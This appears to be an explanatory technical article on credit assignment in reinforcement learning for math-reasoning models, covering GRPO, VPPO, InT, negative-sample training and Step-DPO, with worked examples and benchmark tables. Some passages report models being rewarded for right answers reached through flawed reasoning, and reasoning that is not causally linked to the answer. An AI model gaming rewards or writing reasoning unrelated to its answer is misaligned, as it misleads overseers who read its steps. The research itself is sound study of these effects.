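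The proof assigns all flawed reasoning a single success rate, but some flawed methods work very well. If jumping to a remembered answer succeeds 95% of the time in this example, its average advantage is +0.94, higher than that of sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce incorrect reasoning when it happens to give right answers. Multiple-choice questions make this more likely, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The report on *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions, lists correct answers reached through illogical or false reasoning as a significant limitation.

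Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome training. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning, according to a smaller model that checked each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model solved more problems for every K up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and the trained model did no better on a set with many physics questions.

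When they repeated the training themselves, the share of correct answers reached through sound reasoning rose slowly from the start and kept rising. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Ding and colleagues' flat 30% is compatible with this, because a model can produce more sound solutions even when the flawed share of its correct-answer solutions stays the same. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and that share stays at 30%, sound solutions with right answers rise from 28% to 56% of all attempts, and flawed ones rise from 12% to 24%. The studies still disagree on whether the flawed share falls. They used models of different sizes and different judges, and either could be the reason.

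How much reasoning improves on average may also depend on the mix of problems in the training set. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) separates problems that a model learns to solve during outcome training from those that it does not. Reasoning quality improved substantially on the first group early in training, but stayed low for many problems in the second, even in solutions with right answers.

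Ding and colleagues argue that solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are useful early in training, when the model has few sound ones to learn from. Treating these flawed solutions as failures slowed early progress but gave better results later. Their method therefore gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed one 0, and a wrong answer −1. In a group of seven wrong answers and one flawed solution, the mean reward is −0.88, so the flawed solution is above average and training reinforces it. In a group of five sound solutions, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, the mean is 0.5, so the flawed solutions are below average and training discourages them.

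### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Even a sound solution may have little to do with how the model found its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this by cutting the reasoning off after k tokens and making the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of its original answer at that point, and p_T the probability after all T tokens, then

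causal importance = average over k of the difference between p_k and p_T

where the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A value near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together.

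The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on outcomes in 40 puzzle-like tasks. The causal importance of its reasoning fell in 19 tasks, and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell in 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as the one that reasoned, or slightly better. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. In these experiments, then, outcome training preserved useful reasoning mainly where the model needed it to get the answer.

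*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) found a similar contrast between two tasks. In a scheduling task, at least one of 256 attempts gave the exact schedule for 14% of problems before outcome training and 64% after. In the other task, finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short answers. Its answers improved, but it remained poor at producing the subsequence itself.

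Training on a few examples of reasoning before outcome training can prevent this. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had fallen to nearly zero and had a stronger model write out its reasoning for them. They trained the small model first on this reasoning, without the final answers, and then on outcomes as before. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy was higher too. Adding either measure to the outcome reward also improved both measures without examples or step labels, and accuracy changed little. But neither measures whether the steps are true, so a model could score well on both with reasoning that leads clearly to a wrong answer.

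## What happens to the correct steps of a failed attempt in reinforcement learning?

Outcome training rewards some wrong steps and also penalises correct steps when a later step goes wrong. In the fraction solution, GRPO penalises lines 1 to 4 as strongly as the mistake in line 5.

### One advantage for every token

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and a share p of the rollouts in a group are right. The mean reward is then p. Each right rollout differs from the mean by 1 − p and each wrong one by p, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Dividing each difference by σ, the square root of the variance, gives the two advantages:

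right rollout: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

wrong rollout: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p / (1 − p))

If one of four rollouts succeeds (p = 0.25), the success gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every token of each failure gets about −0.58, including the tokens in correct steps. The penalty is larger on problems that the policy usually solves. If three of the four rollouts succeed, every token of the one failure gets −1.73, even if only its last line is wrong.

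The policy learns nothing from a group of four attempts if all of them fail, which happens often on hard problems. When the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all four attempts fail in 96% of groups.

A penalty in one failure does not necessarily make a correct step rarer, because the same step also appears in successes. Suppose the rollouts that contain a given step succeed with probability q. The step gets the positive advantage in a share q of them and the negative one in the rest, so its average advantage is

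q × (1 − p)/σ − (1 − q) × p/σ = (q − p)/σ

On average, training makes a step more likely if the rollouts containing it succeed more often than the group as a whole. In the example with one success in four, a step that always leads to failure gets an advantage of −0.58 every time. A correct step whose rollouts succeed 30% of the time, compared with 25% overall, gets +0.12 on average. Wen and colleagues' result on sound and flawed reasoning relies on the same principle.

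The main drawback is noise. The +0.12 is an average over many rollouts, each with an advantage of either +1.73 or −0.58, and the standard deviation is about 1.06. The trainer needs about 84 rollouts containing the step before the step's average advantage is as large as its standard error, whereas an accurate step label would give the right sign from the first rollout.

Averaging also sorts steps by how often they lead to success, which doesn't always match whether they are correct. As with rollout labels, a valid opening such as "x = 2k and 3x − 7 = 5k" gets a negative advantage on average if the policy usually fails to double k at the end.

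### Rewarding the correct prefix

Liu and colleagues, who found at least one correct step in 88% of failed rollouts, proposed a way to reward those steps in January 2026. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses a PRM only to locate the first error:

1. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, numbering its steps, and a program checks the final answers.
2. A PRM scores the steps of each wrong solution. The first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first error.
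3. The trainer takes the correct prefix and cuts off its last tokens, as many as there are in the problem's prompt. What remains is the rewarded prefix. The cut discourages the policy from splitting its work into ever smaller steps to earn more reward.
4. A right solution earns a reward of 1 at its last token. A wrong solution earns a smaller reward, α, at the last token of its rewarded prefix.
5. Each token gets credit for any reward that comes at or after it. The credit is 1 throughout a right solution, α in the rewarded prefix of a wrong one, and 0 in the rest of the wrong one.
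6. The trainer averages the credit over each solution's tokens, takes the mean of these averages across the group, and subtracts it from each token's credit.

If the rewarded prefix covers a fraction f of a wrong solution, the solution's average credit is αf. The advantage is therefore

advantage of a token = its credit − mean of the solutions' average credits

VPPO does not divide by the standard deviation. The average credits in a group can be very close together, and dividing by a tiny number would produce huge advantages.

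In the earlier group with one success and three failures, suppose α = 0.5 and the rewarded prefix covers 40% of each failure. Each failure then has an average credit of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the group mean is (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.4. The success gets 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, the rewarded prefixes get 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, and the rest of each failure gets −0.4. If all four fail, the mean is 0.2, so the prefixes get +0.3 and the rest gets −0.2.

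The table compares these values with GRPO's, with and without division by the standard deviation.

| Successes out of four | Tokens | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rewarded prefixes | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| None | Rest of the failures | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| One | The success | +1.73 | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| One | Rewarded prefixes | −0.58 | −0.25 | +0.1 |
| One | Rest of the failures | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
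| Two | The successes | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.4 |
| Two | Rewarded prefixes | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.1 |
| Two | Rest of the failures | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.6 |

VPPO can learn from a group in which every rollout fails, and Liu and colleagues prove that this saves exponentially many samples in an idealised problem. But VPPO can still penalise correct steps. When two of four rollouts succeed, the rewarded prefixes of the failed ones get a value of −0.1. A variant raises such negative values to zero, which helped an instruction-tuned model but made two base models slightly worse.

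In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, two rollouts compute the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. One differentiates the numerator and denominator twice and gets the right answer, 1. The other replaces eˣ and cos x with their Taylor series, which is also a good method, but adds the x² terms incorrectly in step 5 and gets 3/2. GRPO penalises everything in the second rollout, including the choice of method. VPPO can reward the use of Taylor series and penalise the faulty addition, so the policy is more likely to keep both methods.

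All this depends on the PRM finding the first wrong step. Liu and colleagues used the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM and tested it on 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers. It marked the first error in 63% of them, an earlier step in 25% and a later step in 7%, and found no error in the other 5%.

The researchers consider the early marks harmless because VPPO still rewards only correct steps. But the correct steps after an early mark get the full penalty instead of a reward (−0.4 in the example with one success). Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO would have given them only −0.25. The late marks are worse because they lead VPPO to reward wrong steps.

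### How much the prefix reward helps

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and tested them on eight benchmarks, with 16 answers per question. They also tested two earlier ways of adding a PRM to GRPO. Zou and colleagues' method mixes a solution's average PRM score with the reward for its final answer. Chen and colleagues' method gives a failed solution a partial reward that rises with its share of correct steps. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

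| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 16.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Average PRM score mixed in (Zou) | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Partial reward for share of correct steps (Chen) | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

Zou and colleagues' method did worse than GRPO on all three models, and Chen and colleagues' method did worse on two. Both methods combine their step scores into one number for the whole solution, so every token of a failed solution still gets the same advantage.

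Mixing the average PRM score into the reward also narrows the gap between failed and successful attempts. Liu and colleagues gave the PRM score a weight of 0.8 and the final answer 0.2. A wrong solution with an average step score of 0.77 then gets a reward of 0.62, while a right one with an average of 0.95 gets 0.96. With outcome labels alone, the rewards would be 0 and 1.

VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, but some of this gain did not come from step labels. GRPO gained 0.3 to 0.4 points when the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, and VPPO's lead over this version of GRPO was 1.0 to 1.5 points. When they put the division back into VPPO, its best result on the 8-billion-parameter model was 35.9%, below ordinary GRPO. On that model, about two thirds of VPPO's gain over GRPO came from a single competition, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%.

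Accuracy also depends on the size of the prefix reward, α. On the 4-billion-parameter base model, values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 gave almost the same accuracy, but α = 0.9 reduced it to 33.0%, slightly below GRPO. In the group with one success, α = 0.9 would give the prefixes +0.38 and the success +0.48, so finishing a solution correctly would add little.

VPPO's advantage over GRPO was larger when the models had many attempts. On the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions, VPPO raised the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts by 3.5, 6.6 and 2.5 points for the three models. This is consistent with VPPO preserving methods that GRPO would discourage.

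Liu and colleagues also tested whether correct prefixes are worth keeping. They had a model attempt each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times, extracted the correct prefixes from its failed attempts, and sampled 32 continuations from each prefix. For eight problems, all the original attempts failed but at least one continuation succeeded. For one problem, at least one original attempt succeeded but all the continuations failed. But a problem with 32 failed attempts could have up to 1,024 continuations, so the extra sampling may explain some of the difference.

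### Repairing the faulty step

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a fairer comparison. It used 334 olympiad-level problems on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed all 128 attempts. The model then made 32 new attempts at each problem from several starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Share of attempts that succeeded |
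|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Correct prefix | 31 | 0.07% |
| Correct prefix and the original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Correct prefix and a repair written without a reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| Correct prefix and a repair written with a reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

With equal numbers of attempts, starting from the correct prefix was no better than starting over. Removing the wrong step also made almost no difference, probably because the model tended to repeat the mistake or make another. The model needed a better step to continue from, which a first-error label does not provide.

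InT, short for intervention training, teaches the model to write such steps itself. After the model fails at a problem, the trainer shows it the failed solution and a reference solution, and asks it to check each step, find the first error and write a single step to replace it. In the fraction solution, the repair would be 5x = 6x − 14. Yang and colleagues discard repairs that reveal the final answer, and keep the others only if at least one of 32 continuations succeeds. They fine-tune the model on the correct prefix followed by the repair, and then train it with ordinary GRPO.

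A repair that passes the success filter is likely to be useful, but the step it replaced may not have been the first error. A model that can see a reference solution may pick the wrong step and still write a helpful replacement.

The fine-tuning worked best when it included the correct prefix but left out the successful continuation. In a test on 235 problems, a model trained this way solved 202 at least once. A model trained without the prefix solved 162, and one trained on both the prefix and the continuation solved 111. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model not trained on the prefix may take a different route, where the repair no longer applies. Training on the continuation may make the model explore less during reinforcement learning.

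The final model averaged 33.7% across four test sets and the training problems, compared with 28.3% for reinforcement learning alone. On just the test sets, the averages were 34.9% and 32.0%, so about half of the gap came from the training problems. For two of the test sets, the score was the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. Fine-tuning on complete reference solutions before reinforcement learning gave an average of 21.2% on the test sets, below the untrained model's 25.1%.

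The researchers think this difference arises because the reference solutions are so unlike the model's own writing that learning to copy them disrupts what the model already does well. A repair usually has fewer than 200 tokens, while a full attempt averages nearly 7,000, so most of InT's training text is the model's own work.

InT and VPPO both encourage correct prefixes and make some use of groups in which every attempt fails. Such groups made up more than 80% of the total when Yang and colleagues began reinforcement learning on their hard problems. VPPO learns from these groups directly, while InT makes them less common by teaching the model to avoid the mistakes. InT needs a reference solution for every training problem, and VPPO needs a reliable PRM. Yang and colleagues did not compare InT with any PRM method, partly because they knew of no high-quality PRM for their Qwen3 models.

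### Training on failures alone

Penalising whole failures may do less damage to correct steps than the GRPO formula suggests. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only on successful attempts, with a reward of +1 for every token, and others only on failed attempts, with a reward of −1 for every token.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

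| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with successes weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The version trained only on failures came within a point of GRPO with one attempt and did better than GRPO with 256. Training only on successes improved the first attempt but reduced the number of problems the model could solve with many attempts. The differences on AIME with many attempts are small in absolute terms, because one problem out of 30 is 3.3 points.

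Zhu and colleagues explain the result by looking at how a penalty changes the model's next-token probabilities. A model computes a number called a logit for every possible token and converts the logits into probabilities. Let s be the token that the model chose in a failed solution, v any other token, and π a token's probability. The penalty changes the logits in proportion to

chosen token: −π(s) × (1 − π(s))

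every other token: +π(v) × π(s)

Suppose that after "5x = 6x −" the model gives "7" a probability of 30%, "14" 60%, and everything else 10%. It writes "7" and fails. The penalty lowers the logit of "7" by 0.21, raises that of "14" by 0.18, and raises the others by 0.03 in total. Most of the increase goes to "14", the correct number, because the model already gave it the highest probability, even though the label doesn't specify which number is correct.

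The formula also explains why the model remains likely to write many correct steps after the penalty. If the model gave a token in line 2 a probability of 99%, the penalty lowers that token's logit by only about 0.01. Penalties have little effect on grammar, copied numbers and routine algebra because the model gives those tokens probabilities close to 100%.

Correct choices that the model is unsure about receive a much larger penalty. If it chose the Taylor series over differentiation with 50% probability, the penalty is 0.25, the largest value the formula allows. VPPO's prefix reward should therefore matter most at these points, where the policy chooses between methods.

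The redistribution also helps only when the model already has a good alternative. If "14" had a probability of 2% and another wrong number had 60%, penalizing "7" would mostly make the other wrong number more likely. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics, and say that other model families need testing. They also found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone. Adding successes at a tenth of the usual weight prevented this decline.

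Training on failures alone also uses groups in which every rollout is wrong. Zhu and colleagues did not subtract the group's mean reward, so each of these rollouts kept its reward of −1. A trainer can therefore still use the outcome labels in such groups without locating any errors.

The experiment did not test step labels, so it does not show how much they would have added. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the gain was one to two points over GRPO, which already penalizes failures and rewards successes.

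### When a penalty also lowers right answers

Zhu and colleagues' formula describes one position in one solution. But a model uses the same weights for every position and solution, so penalizing one solution can also change the probability of others. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on correct answers in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*.

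The researchers took problems for which the model's eight rollouts included both right and wrong solutions. For each problem, they applied a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model and measured how the probability of the right solutions changed. For many problems it barely rose, and for some it fell. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties for wrong solutions and kept only the rewards for right ones, the probability rose much more on average.

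The smallest increases came on problems where the failed solutions were nearly correct. One problem from Deng and colleagues asks how many primes below 30 are also odd. The correct and incorrect solutions both list the primes and the odd numbers, then look for numbers in both lists. The incorrect solution leaves 29 out of its list of odd numbers and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises all of the shared reasoning along with the omission. Another failed solution gave the right answer in the wrong format.

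Deng and colleagues' theory gives a score for how much a penalty on token j of a failed solution holds back the right solutions:

influence of token j = sum over the tokens k of the right solutions of w(j, k) × (h(j) · h(k))

Here h is the vector the model uses to represent the text before a token, and the dot product is large when two vectors are similar. The weight w measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two tokens. In the problem about primes, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" had high scores, although they were part of correct reasoning.

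The score can replace a step label. Deng and colleagues' method, NTHR, reduces the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold and leaves the other penalties unchanged. It needs no PRM or annotator, but it needs at least one correct solution in the group for comparison. It therefore cannot help when every rollout fails, the case in which VPPO differs most from GRPO.

Over full training runs, NTHR raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points compared with GRPO. These figures are uncertain because each model gave only one answer per problem. The largest gain, from 33.9% to 36.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model, came entirely from one set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5%.

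Rewarding only successes, with no penalties for failures, lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 41.1% with ordinary GRPO to 39.8%, while NTHR raised it to 41.9%. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that failures are useful, even though some penalties also make right answers less likely. Deng and colleagues' displacement figures describe the probability of particular right solutions after one update, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy after long training.

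*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to agents that use search tools. It finds that displacement comes not only from similarity to right answers but also from the disproportionately large effect on the update of failed responses to which the model assigned low probability.

Nearly correct failures may be among the most useful training examples, which is a drawback of dropping them to avoid displacement. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns substantially more from near misses than from random wrong answers. A trainer that can locate the error in a near miss can keep the example without penalising the correct steps it shares with right solutions.

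## What changes when a preference pair is built at the faulty step?

Building a preference pair at the faulty step is one way to avoid penalizing the correct steps of a failed solution, because both continuations start from the same correct prefix.

### What the loss compares

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − log(π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x))])

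Here x is the text that both continuations share, w is the preferred continuation and l is the rejected one. The model in training gives a continuation the probability π, and a frozen reference copy gives it π_ref, so each logarithm measures how much more or less likely training has made that continuation. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, used as the predicted probability that w is better. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference copy. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss.

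Before training, the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. In the earlier example of implicit step scores, training raised the probability of "5x = 6x − 14" from 60% to 75% and lowered that of "5x = 6x − 7" from 20% to 5%. With β = 0.4, the expression inside σ is 0.4 × (0.22 + 1.39) = 0.64, and the loss falls to 0.42. DPO weights each pair by how far the model is from ranking it correctly, so this pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.34 and it has less influence on the next update.

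The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If training had moved the probabilities to 30% and 2%, the loss would also be 0.42, even though the correct line would be half as likely as before.

### Two pairs from the fraction problem

A whole-solution pair matches a complete correct solution with the failed six-line one. If both began with the same four lines, the terms for those lines would cancel in the loss, because a solution's log probability is the sum of its lines' log probabilities. But solutions sampled separately seldom match word for word. If the correct one begins differently, for example with "Let n be the numerator", nothing cancels, and the loss pushes down the probability of every line in the failed solution.

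| Text in the failed solution | Whole solutions with different wording | Whole solutions with identical lines 1 to 4 | Pair built at line 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 to 4 | Down | No direct change | No direct change |
| "5x = 6x −" in line 5 | Down | No direct change | No direct change |
| "7" in line 5 | Down | Down | Down |
| "So x = 7" in line 6 | Down | Down | Not in the pair |

Training on either whole-solution pair also discourages line 6, although it follows correctly from line 5. When the two solutions are worded differently, the model can reduce the loss by learning to call the numerator n instead of x, a change unrelated to the multiplication.

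### How Step-DPO builds its pairs

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built about 10,000 such pairs for mathematics in three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and a program keeps the solutions with wrong answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each solution in order and marks the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected continuation.
3. The model continues several times from the correct prefix. The trainer keeps a continuation that reaches the right answer and uses its first step as the preferred one.

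People or GPT-4 may also have to check the preferred steps for trace errors.

The researchers compared whole-solution and step pairs on the 5,000 test problems of MATH. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Before | 5,000 whole-solution pairs | 5,000 step pairs | 10,000 step pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 |

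With equal numbers of pairs, training on step pairs scored 0.8 points higher than training on whole-solution pairs for the smaller model and 1.6 points higher for the larger. The standard error of a single score on a test of this size is about 0.7 points, so the smaller lead could easily be chance. Doubling the number of step pairs did not improve the smaller model's score. The models trained on whole solutions were also worse at telling preferred from rejected text on validation pairs, as one would expect if the error is hard to find among the many other differences between two solutions.

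The source of the preferred step mattered about as much as the kind of pair. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the corrections and 55.8% when it wrote its own. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the very low probability the model assigns to GPT-4's wording, which is hard to raise through training.

### Eight times as much synthetic data

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, reported a much larger effect, measured as the equivalent increase in training data. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on sets of different sizes. Training the models on their own correct solutions to the same problems worked as well as doubling the number of synthetic problems. Adding failed solutions through ordinary DPO gave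 no improvement over imitating the original solutions, but adding them through preference pairs that took account of the faulty step worked as well as having eight times as many problems.

Eight times as much data lowers the error rate by much less than a factor of eight. On MATH, the error rate of the models trained by imitation fell in proportion to D^−0.05, where D is the size of the synthetic dataset, so eight times as much data lowers it by about a tenth, for example from 60% to 54%. On GSM8K, where the exponent was −0.15, the reduction is about 27%. The eightfold figure also leaves out the computation needed to find the faulty steps. The researchers sampled eight failed solutions per problem and used rollouts to estimate the chance of success after every step.

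The pairs behind this result differed slightly from the one at line 5. Setlur and colleagues cut each failed solution off after its "first pit", the earliest step with the lowest estimated chance of success, and paired what remained with a complete correct solution. If the pit were line 5, the rejected text would be lines 1 to 5, so the loss could still lower the probability of the correct prefix. The experiment therefore shows the value of dropping everything after the faulty step, but not how much more the trainer would gain by moving the prefix into the shared text.

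Their theory does assume a shared prefix. The advantage of a step is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. If the trainer draws the preferred steps according to their advantages, DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that maximises

sum over steps of log π(step) × exp(advantage / β)

In the earlier rollout example, the chance of success fell from 0.75 after line 4 to 0.125 after the false line 5, an advantage of −0.625. If every continuation from the correct line 5 succeeds, that line's advantage is +0.25. With β = 0.4, the correct line gets about nine times the weight of the false one. Steps that barely change the chance of success get weights close to 1, so training concentrates on the steps where the choice affects success.

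### Spurious steps in correct solutions

This weighting also explains how training on failed solutions can correct a habit learned from successful ones. In one of Setlur and colleagues' examples, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. A model correctly adds the gifts to get 45, then writes that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 in total. It ignores the 200, halves 100 to get 50, and correctly answers 5. A model that imitates this solution learns the useless doubling as part of the method, and on another problem it might use the result of a similar step in its answer.

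To test this explanation, the researchers inserted steps that usually led to wrong answers into solutions that still ended correctly. Training on these solutions made a model less accurate and more likely to write such steps. Further training on preference pairs built from the model's failures then raised its accuracy by more than 6%. Imitation treats every step of a successful solution as equally good, whereas rollouts give the inserted steps a low advantage because solutions continued from them fail more often.

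But this works only if the model sometimes fails after the spurious step. If it has learned to recover every time, the rollouts succeed, the step gets a good score and training reinforces it. Setlur and colleagues saw a related failure in a toy problem where a model must find a path through a star-shaped graph. The only hard choice is the first node after the centre. Per-step DPO taught the model to make that choice when training started from an early or intermediate checkpoint. When the model had already memorised its training examples, every step looked successful and the method didn't help.

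Correct solutions can also supply rejected steps. A fuller version of the method searches successful attempts for steps with a low chance of success and uses the text up to those steps as rejected examples. This lowered the error rate on MATH at every dataset size tested.

### Choosing the step by search

Several methods choose the faulty step by tree search, which OmegaPRM also uses to estimate success rates for partial solutions. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) pairs two next steps that branch from the same partial solution but have different estimated values. *CPL* (2024) argues that building pairs only at first errors explores too few possible solutions, and gives more weight to pairs whose steps differ more in advantage. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues score every step in the solution because Step-DPO ignores all but one.

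Controlled comparisons give mixed results. *GPO* (2025) found that DPO with pairs built at a critical step scored higher than ordinary DPO on all seven tests, by 1 to 7 percentage points. *PIPA* (2025) compared whole-answer annotation with step-level annotation from tree search, using the same algorithms and data. Step-level annotation improved results on MATH but sometimes worsened them on the easier GSM8K. *PIPA* also found that the probability of correct solutions fell during training with ordinary DPO and rose with Step-DPO. This is direct evidence that training on whole-solution pairs can lower the loss by making both solutions less likely.

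The contrast between paired steps seems to matter as well as their labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) compared three ways of training a model on the same step-labelled data to answer questions using retrieved documents. With DPO pairs, the model gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time on average. Imitating only the preferred steps did worse, and training on unpaired steps marked right or wrong did worst, at 28.0%.

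### Newer models and online reinforcement learning

Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*. They taught three models to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then trained each with whole-solution DPO, Step-DPO or GRPO on the same data budget. The table shows average accuracy in percent on four tests of mathematics, science and logic.

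| Model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 |

Step pairs beat whole-solution pairs by 6 to 8 points, a much larger gap than in 2024. The gap was widest on AIME 2024 for all three models, at 10 to 12.5 points. It may have grown because long solutions contain more correct text for a whole-solution pair to penalise. Xiong and colleagues also propose a method in which a small added module writes a short plan before each step. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method averaged 66.1% when trained on step pairs and 55.3% on whole-solution pairs.

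Step-DPO outperformed whole-solution DPO, but GRPO, which received only outcome labels, finished within a point of Step-DPO on every model. GRPO may have been at a disadvantage, because its training used only four attempts per problem and stopped each at 4,096 tokens, while the tests allowed 16,384. With more attempts and a higher token limit, GRPO might have outperformed Step-DPO, although training would also have required more computation.

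Online training removes two weaknesses of a fixed set of preference pairs. The pairs record mistakes from an earlier version of the model, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that DPO cannot discover better solutions outside its data. GRPO samples new attempts as the model changes. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) also refreshes its step pairs, by running a new search with the current model in each round.

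Online training can also make step-level comparisons without step labels. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) branches attempts from shared prefixes and uses GRPO to compare the branches' outcomes. The shared prefix limits each comparison to the steps after it, which partly serves the purpose of a first-error label. Under a simplifying assumption about the probabilities of winning and losing branches, the update has the same form as step-level DPO and differs only in how it weights each comparison.

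Step pairs may still help a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-RL on their step pairs, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 51.7% to 53.2%. They did not compare this with more reinforcement learning on the same problems, so the gain may come from the additional training.

### When the pair teaches something else

A correct step and an incorrect one usually differ in other ways too. In an example from Lai and colleagues' data, the model must find the positive remainder of −2505 modulo 12. The rejected step adds a multiple of 12 but gets the sum wrong, writing −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30 instead of 15. The preferred step, which is more than twice as long, divides by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3. Training on this pair therefore favours division and longer explanations as well as correct arithmetic, and it discourages adding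 multiples of 12, even though that method is valid.

A trainer can reduce this problem by changing as little of the faulty step as possible. *MDPO* (2025) constructs the preferred step by correcting only the calculation error, which in Lai and colleagues' example would mean changing 30 to 15. Minimal repairs are harder when the error is a bad plan. Having another model make the repair also brings back the unfamiliar wording that made GPT-4's corrections less useful.

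A misplaced error mark does more damage in a step pair than in a whole-solution pair. Suppose a judge wrongly marks line 4 of the fraction solution, 5x = 2(3x − 7), as an error, and the model's new continuation from line 3 goes straight to 5x = 6x − 14. Both lines are true, but the loss lowers the probability of line 4 only. In a whole-solution pair, the loss would lower the probability of many lines, including line 4, and other pairs could raise it again through correct solutions that contain it. Most step pairs on this problem would use line 4 only as context, so they would do little to raise its probability again.

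If the judge marks line 6 instead, the false line 5 becomes part of the supposedly correct prefix. To reach 14, the model then has to fix the mistake in its continuation. The pair therefore trains the model to correct itself, which is useful, but doesn't train it to avoid the mistake in line 5.

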